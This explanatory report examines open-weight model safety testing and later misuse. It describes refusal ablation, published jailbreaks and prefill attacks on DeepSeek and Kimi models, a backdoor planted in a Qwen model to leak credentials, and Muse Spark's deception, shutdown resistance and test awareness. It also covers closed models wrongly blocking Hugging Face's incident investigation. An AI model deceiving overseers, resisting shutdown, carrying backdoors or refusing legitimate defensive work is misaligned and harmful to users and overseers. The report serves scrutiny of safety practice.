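OpenAI published enough detail about its attack on gpt-oss for outsiders to find the attack's weak points. Other developers' release documents can be much shorter, and readers may not be able to tell whether the capability scores come from the released model or from a version without refusals.

A developer may have run a test that a document doesn't mention, and either reported the result elsewhere or kept it private. Readers can be sure that a developer didn't run a test only if the developer says so, as Meta did for its Code World Model.

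### Inkling: a conclusion without scores

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling (975 billion parameters) on 15 July 2026 and those of Inkling-Small (276 billion) on 30 July. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so Thinking Machines mainly assessed how much risk they would add beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

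Thinking Machines' own tests covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered direct requests for harmful content, misuse of the models as agents with tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages. In each case, the company found the results in line with those of other open-weight models.

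Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged against the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields |
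| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Thinking Machines writes that it gave these organisations "early access" but doesn't specify what kind. In the same post it recommends "white-box access" for vetted safety researchers, but it doesn't use that term for the four testers. They may have had an API, a fine-tuning service or the weights themselves. The kind of access matters most for FAR.AI, because a tester trying to bring out dangerous capabilities through an ordinary API would have had to get past the model's refusals by prompting. The phrase "early access" is therefore not evidence that anyone outside the company attacked the weights.

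Thinking Machines also summarises the four sets of findings together in the post, reporting that the testers either found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, "where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The second finding is much less reassuring than the first, since attackers can cheaply remove the safeguards of existing open-weight models too.

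For its white-box test, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its CBRN and cybersecurity evaluations. It reports that these helpful-only variants provided no new uplift (additional help to an attacker) and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls such variants "refusal-suppressed variants" and reaches the same conclusion. Neither document gives the variants' scores.

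Without the scores, readers can't tell whether "comparable" means a difference of one point or ten. Thinking Machines also doesn't say whether it removed the refusals of the models it compared Inkling with. If it left them in place, the comparison probably overstated Inkling's danger relative to the other models, as OpenAI's comparison did for gpt-oss.

It would also help to know how often the models refused the test questions before and after the fine-tuning that removed refusals. Thinking Machines says removing refusals did not reveal substantially greater capability. On gpt-oss, it made a large difference in one biology test, because the released model had refused nearly every question. If Inkling already answered most of the questions, the helpful-only version had little room to improve, and the test mostly repeated the ordinary capability evaluation.

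Thinking Machines calls the work a study to elicit worst-case capabilities, but the only training it describes made the models more compliant. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. An attacker who did the same with Inkling might produce a model more capable in those areas than the helpful-only variants. Thinking Machines' main argument for release could still hold, because the attacker could instead train one of the comparable or stronger models already available. But this would require those models to improve about as much, which wasn't tested in the reported work.

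One strength of the study is that it covered both sizes. Inkling-Small does better than Inkling on some tests. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the smaller model scored 80.2% on a test of fixing software faults, and the larger scored 77.6%. More people can also run Inkling-Small, because its compressed version can run on a single high-end GPU, while Inkling needs at least four. A developer that attacked only Inkling could have missed problems in the smaller model.

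Publishing the variants' scores on standard multiple-choice tests would probably have helped attackers little, since the scores contain no instructions. Thinking Machines says it plans to publish a more detailed framework covering evaluations, access criteria and the conditions for stopping a release.

### Code World Model and the non-expert attacker

Meta released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, in September 2025. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) compared it with three open-weight models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. They concluded that it added no risk beyond what those models already posed, and Meta published the weights. Meta had done less before releasing the Llama 4 family a few months earlier. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) criticised the company for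 releasing those models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

Song and colleagues left out malicious fine-tuning because they assumed a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". This is a poor assumption for a model anyone can download, since ablation or a small amount of fine-tuning is enough to remove most models' refusals.

The assumption would be weak even if these attacks required real expertise, because an attacker can use a model that an expert has already altered. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that people can adapt open-weight files and redistribute them. If 10,000 people download a model and only 10 know how to remove its refusals, one of those 10 can publish the altered version for the other 9,990 to use.

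Meta also intended the model for researchers, many of whom are experts in developing language models. *CWM*, the model's technical report, describes the checkpoints Meta published from several stages of training to help them. An attacker could start from an earlier checkpoint, which may have had less safety training than the final model.

The more important question is whether malicious fine-tuning would have changed the conclusion. The table shows the cybersecurity results. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and Hack The Box provides practice machines for users to break into. Each model had 10 attempts of 15 minutes each at every challenge, except on the WMDP questions.

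| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity questions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Cybench challenges solved | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Hack The Box machines taken over | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Meta's private exploit challenges | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

These results don't suggest that Code World Model was ahead of the others, but the tests were too small to detect a modest lead. If the results are independent, the difference between two models on Cybench has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. None of the models took over a practice machine, even though Meta told them which vulnerabilities were present and helped them past steps they failed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the models could do because the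 models had only basic tools.

Removing refusals alone would probably have made little difference. Song and colleagues report that refusals were rare in the chemistry and biology tests, with gpt-oss refusing 3% to 4% of the time on two of them. On Cybench, gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the challenge, which may have been a mild form of refusal. If so, removing it would have raised gpt-oss's score and made Code World Model look less dangerous by comparison.

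The lack of testing after further training in hacking is a bigger gap. Code World Model did better at software engineering than other open-weight models of its size, so it might have been a good starting point for an attacker. It would also have been much cheaper to train than the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. But an attacker could already train any of the three comparison models, and gpt-oss had done slightly better on Cybench. Meta's decision may therefore have been right, but the availability of those models justifies it much better than the attacker's supposed lack of skill. To test that argument, Meta would have needed to give all four models the same training.

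Song and colleagues recognise that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning and say they intend to try it. The May 2026 version of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* still describes this as future work.

### Muse Glimmer: one rating measured, two inferred

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it trained by distilling its larger model, Muse Spark. Meta designed Glimmer to run as an agent on people's own computers. In its model card on Hugging Face, Meta rates Glimmer's risk "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which covers AI systems that escape human oversight.

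Only the chemistry and biology rating came from tests of Glimmer. Meta inferred the other two ratings because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings in those areas. The card marks both as inferred.

The table gives the chemistry and biology scores from the card. The last column adds Muse Spark 1.0's scores from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026.

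| Test (% correct) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capability Test | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| WMDP biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
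| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Meta concludes that Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open-weight ones, and is therefore unlikely to enable new threats. The scores mostly support this. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, on every test, but the gap on ProtocolQA was only 1.7 points. Glimmer can also run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so many more people could use a model that performs about as well on that test.

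Kimi K3 outscored Muse Spark 1.0 on three of the six tests, and Meta had judged that Muse Spark would be "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards. Meta also based that judgement on other evidence, so Kimi K3 doesn't necessarily belong in the same category. Still, a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model isn't necessarily safe, because the best one may already be dangerous.

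Inferring Glimmer's cybersecurity rating from a stronger model makes sense as far as capability goes. Muse Spark 1.0 solved 65.4% of the Cybench challenges on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, on a slightly smaller set. Muse Spark solved none of the scenarios in a harder test. Glimmer is generally weaker and unlikely to do much better, although Meta built it specifically for agentic work and it could be stronger than expected at particular tasks.

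Meta bases Muse Spark's cybersecurity rating partly on the model's limited hacking ability and partly on its refusals and the systems that monitor users for misuse. The refusals and monitoring don't carry over to Glimmer, though, because an attacker can train the refusals away and Meta can't monitor private copies. The rating for open weights should therefore rest on hacking ability alone.

The inferred rating for loss of control is weaker still, because it depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. Meta reports that Muse Spark showed some deception and resistance to being shut down in controlled tests, which Meta considered acceptable partly because the model's abilities were limited. A smaller model isn't necessarily less inclined to behave this way. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before.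 Only tests on Glimmer could show whether it picked up these tendencies.

The card doesn't mention a version of Glimmer with its refusals removed, or any outside testers. Meta also ran its safety tests for common uses on Glimmer with request and reply filters added. Those results are useful to a business that will keep the filters, but they don't apply to a private copy run without them.

### A larger Muse model

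On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as a later version of Muse Spark. This release is a much harder case than Glimmer because of the risks Meta had found in version 1.0. Meta had reduced version 1.0's chemistry and biology risk to "moderate or lower" with refusals and with systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, but it can't impose those systems on people who run the weights themselves.

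Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions additional safety training and reports strong safeguards. Meta says the model met its framework's thresholds for release, refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and promises a full evaluation report. The most useful result in those documents would be the model's chemistry and biology capability after someone trains away its refusals. Strong refusals in the released version would be much weaker evidence, especially since Meta released it with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

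*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

### The release documents compared

The table compares these documents with OpenAI's account of gpt-oss. "Not reported" means only that the document doesn't describe that test or access.

| Release | Refusals removed before capability tests? | Attacks on the weights | Who ran the tests | Outsiders held the weights? | Scores published? |
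|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Yes | Training to comply and to be more capable in biology and hacking | OpenAI; SecureBio also tested an altered version | Not reported | Yes, including for altered versions |
| Code World Model (2025) | No | Meta deliberately left out malicious fine-tuning | Meta | Not reported in the test set-up | Yes, for the unaltered model |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (2026) | Yes | Training to comply | Thinking Machines; four organisations tested Inkling with "early access" | Not reported | Not for the altered versions |
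| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Not reported | Not reported | Meta | Not reported | Yes for chemistry and biology; the other two ratings were inferred |

Thinking Machines ran a more relevant test than Meta did for Code World Model, but Meta published more that readers can check. Readers can see Song and colleagues' scores and which models they compared, and can dispute what fine-tuning would have changed. For Inkling, readers have to trust Thinking Machines' judgement that two sets of unpublished results were comparable.

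The largest gap is in the outside access column, where none of the four documents describes an outside group holding the weights before release and choosing its own attack. Apertus's developers came closer by giving outside evaluators access to a version without refusals. With this approach, the developer still decides how to remove the refusals, but the evaluators don't have to test a model that refuses to answer.

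### Other large open-weight models

Thinking Machines' two model cards also include safety scores for recent models from NVIDIA, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. The scores come from StrongREJECT and FORTRESS, another public benchmark, which has both adversarial and harmless requests. A higher score appears to be better on all three measures (StrongREJECT and the two types of FORTRESS request). For StrongREJECT, this reverses the original scale, on which a higher score meant a more harmful answer.

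| Model | Developer | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba | 77.3% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| MiMo V2.5 | Xiaomi | 64.8% | 94.6% | 99.3% |
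| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

All seven models scored at least 98.5% on StrongREJECT, so that test hardly distinguishes between them. On the adversarial half of FORTRESS, the same models ranged from 36.0% to 78.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling look identical on StrongREJECT but very different on FORTRESS, so a single refusal score can reveal little even about an unaltered model.

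Neither benchmark measures what a model can do once its refusals are removed. The scores also come from a competitor, so they are not evidence of what the six developers tested before release. The same is true of Meta's figures for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which outscored Glimmer on four of the six chemistry and biology tests. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Mistral had published a method for moderating inputs but no further capability testing. Their statement describes Mistral's published safety framework at the time and may not apply to later models.

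### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act bears most directly on these releases. It exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties, but the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, whatever their licence. Constantin (2026) also writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption doesn't extend to frontier models.

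Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to document that testing. It doesn't specify that testers must alter the weights. A developer could therefore do extensive adversarial testing using only prompts and learn little about how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to help developers comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages their developers to concentrate instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warning downstream users about risks.

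Signing the Code is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral had committed to it, while Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to companies that refuse, so Meta would have to show compliance another way for any model with systemic risk. Smaller models may fall outside these duties. Meta doesn't count Glimmer as frontier AI under its own framework, but the Act's category doesn't depend on Meta's definition.

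When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025, they found no enforceable rules elsewhere aimed specifically at testing advanced open-weight models. In the United States, President Trump had rescinded a 2023 order that set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers, which left a voluntary risk-management framework from the standards agency NIST. China's 2023 rules on generative AI covered both open and closed models but focused on content, intellectual property and users' rights. The United Kingdom had a government institute that evaluated advanced models but no framework aimed at open weights.

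They conclude that one company can consider a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes it with minimal evaluation. Even when a company has a safety framework, outsiders cannot verify that the company followed it or that it works.

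## What happened to open models after release

White-box testing before release assumes that people who download a model will alter it. By 2026, many open-weight models had been public long enough to check this. Many people do alter them, and soon after release, but there is much less evidence about what they use the altered models for.

### Counts of altered models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 models with ablated refusals in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by WXXI News. Researchers at a US counterterrorism centre in Nebraska found that models with ablated refusals outnumbered those altered by other methods. Later that year, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* put the number at more than 8,000.

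The CBS figure comes from searching Hugging Face for the technique's usual name. This search counts copies of the same altered model separately and misses altered models that go by another name. Hugging Face also hosts far more models of every kind than it did in 2024, so part of the rise may reflect the site's growth.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a more careful count. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 rejected about 30% of them as false positives and classified the rest as follows.

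| Type of listing | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merges of several models | 547 | 4% |
| Malicious datasets | 178 | 1% |

Two-thirds of the listings are copies that involve no new attack. These copies still matter because compression lets people run a model on cheaper hardware. The 3,471 originals include cases where different people altered the same released model. All the figures depend on how accurately GPT-5 sorted the listings.

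The researchers also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. These projects are somewhat better evidence of use than a listing, because someone has built an application around the model, though some of them may have no users.

The largest figures come from the developer of a popular tool for removing refusals, who has an obvious interest in making it look popular. He claimed that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded them 13 million times (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times).

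If he is right, the average altered model had about 3,700 downloads, but most of them probably had far fewer. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models on the site accounted for 80% of all downloads.

Download counts are also a rough measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates, because the public counts are less precise. *The ATOM Report* (2026) describes large, unexplained variations in the historical figures and notes that downloads alone don't show which models people use. The roughly 1,500 models it tracks had over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. The 13 million downloads would be about 0.4% of that total, although the two figures cover different periods.

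### The time from release to alteration

The Financial Times tried the removal tool on Meta's Llama 3.3, a model from 2024. The Irish Times reports that this took less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, and that the altered model answered questions the original had refused. The article gives examples of the answers but no refusal rates, and doesn't say whether an expert checked their accuracy. The test is good evidence that removing refusals no longer takes an expert, but weak evidence that the resulting model could help someone do serious harm.

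The tool's developer also says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. This too is his own claim, but the newspaper's test makes it plausible. Google responded that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models before launch. If 90 minutes is roughly right, a model's developer has almost no time after release to notice a problem before altered copies circulate.

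Very large models may take longer. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 12 days after offering the model through an API, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* describes running a model of this size on a single consumer machine as practically impossible.

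Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals ablated. That may be true of popular small models, but the published totals aren't broken down by size, so they offer little evidence that it's true of the largest ones.

### Tests by outsiders

Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, and government institutes now do so regularly. Some run the weights themselves, which does not necessarily involve attacking them.

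The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind those of the leading American models. The report also covered the model's cost, but not its safeguards.

CAISI also downloaded GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The safeguard tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) all used prompts. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of 10 tasks that required it to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) as an agent. CAISI did not test any version with its trained refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

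Leaving GLM-5.2's refusals in place may have made little difference for hacking, because the model attempted the work anyway. Leaving them in place matters more for biology, where the model still refused some sensitive questions. CAISI scored whether the model answered those questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Its assessment therefore doesn't show how much useful biological help someone could get from GLM-5.2 after ablating its refusals.

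The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks without going through the developers' own services. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes AISI's tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but complied after a few repeated attempts. AISI made no special effort to draw out more capability and thinks it slightly underestimated the models.

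AISI found that the two models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. This gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before similar capabilities become available without a provider's controls.

Other tests used hosted models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. The institutes gave Kimi K3 a 32-step attack to carry out on a simulated company network, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of 10 attempts.

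The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it initial access. They note that the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the end. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss and all the comparison models scored zero on simulated networks without hints. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the baseline for marginal risk has moved quickly.

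In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the non-profit FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API. They found that the model refused every direct harmful request but gave harmful answers 98% to 100% of the time under three simple attacks, one of which was a jailbreak already published for the previous version. On the MLCommons benchmark, the same model had given fewer unsafe replies to a fixed set of attacks than to plain requests, so a good result on that set did not reliably predict how it would respond to other attacks.

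The attacks also left nearly all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability in biology, chemistry and programming intact. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks often made older models' answers worse, but testers can't assume that this still holds.

FAR.AI reported a similar contrast in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) shows that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers controlled how its answer began.

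### Evidence of misuse

There are few documented cases of people misusing altered text models. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended the removal tool. Several accounts on X said they had used ablated models to generate pornography.

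The chat-room claim is weak evidence because nobody has verified it, the person didn't identify the model, and the story doesn't connect the claim to an actual attack. The forum exchange is better evidence that criminals know about the tool, but it doesn't show that anyone used an altered model in a scam. The accounts on X are fairly believable, since people have little reason to invent using a model for pornography, but much pornography is legal. None of these cases shows an altered model enabling a serious crime that would otherwise have failed.

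This lack of cases is only slightly reassuring, because developers can't see what people do with private copies. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons, and CBS News attributes the discovery partly to the company's oversight of its closed system. Suppose 100 people misuse a hosted model and another 100 misuse a private copy. If the provider catches 40 of the first group and the police catch 2 of the second, the hosted model will seem to be misused 20 times as often, even though the same number of people misused each.

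Counts of altered models can't make up for the missing cases, because many users have legitimate reasons to avoid refusals, and their downloads look the same as a scammer's. The head of the AI security company Alice told WXXI News that altered models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher said the police could use them to simulate attacks. EdgeRunner AI removed refusals because they got in the way of soldiers' questions.

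The counts also don't show what would have happened without a particular release. Suppose 1,000 people download an altered version of a new model, and 900 of them would otherwise have used an altered version of an older one. The release has added 100 users of altered models and given the other 900 whatever extra capability the new model has.

Altered models can also harm the people who download them. In a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a model's original safeguards may be missing by the time a company gets hold of it. They advise companies to use cryptographic signatures to check that a file is the one its developer published.

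Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the altered model encountered its trigger while working as a coding agent, it handed over a project's credentials. The experiment doesn't show how common backdoored models are, but the number of compressed copies on Hugging Face suggests that many people get their models from third parties.

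### Open models in defence

The best-documented benefit of open weights in 2026 came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

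This is stronger evidence than any of the misuse reports, because it involves a named organisation, a real intrusion and a specific reason why the closed models didn't help. It is still a single case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Providers of closed models could give vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

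Also in July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged that open models carry risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness lets people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have a commercial interest in whether open weights are prohibited.

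Outsiders clearly find flaws in open models, but there is less evidence that developers fix them. The published jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model still worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July about a jailbreak of two Kimi models, wrote again about a week later, and published a post about it on 12 September. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică* reports that, according to Mindgard, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment. Moonshot said it values outside contributions and was discussing the findings.

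The attacks by Mindgard and FAR.AI on these models also worked through prompts, so testers could have used the same approach on a closed model. Experiments that required the weights, such as the work on refusal directions and on why refusals are so shallow, better support the companies' argument.

### Pre-release predictions and later events

Laboratory experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggested that anyone with a model's weights could remove its refusals quickly and cheaply, and the thousands of altered models now online support this. These models also cast doubt on Meta's reason for leaving malicious fine-tuning out of its Code World Model tests, which was that attackers would lack the expertise.

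It is much harder to check whether attackers train models to be more dangerous, as OpenAI did when testing gpt-oss. Most of the altered models in public listings have only had their refusals removed. The 178 malicious datasets suggest that some people share material for further training, but a group that trained a model to help with weapons would have good reason to keep it private. Public listings reveal very little about the well-resourced attacker that OpenAI assumed.

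Developers' predictions about capability also remain largely unchecked. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would stay below its High threshold even after malicious training, and Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling without refusals was comparable to other open models. Outsiders can now download these models and repeat the tests with better data and newer methods. AISI and CAISI have the skills and computing power to do this, but their 2026 assessments covered other models. CAISI left the trained refusals in place, and AISI did no special elicitation.

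Moonshot used a different kind of safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related material from the model's later training, which lowered the model's score on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Even so, Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts the model only a few points below Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. An outside team with enough hardware could fine-tune the released model on similar material and measure how much of the lost 9.5 points comes back.
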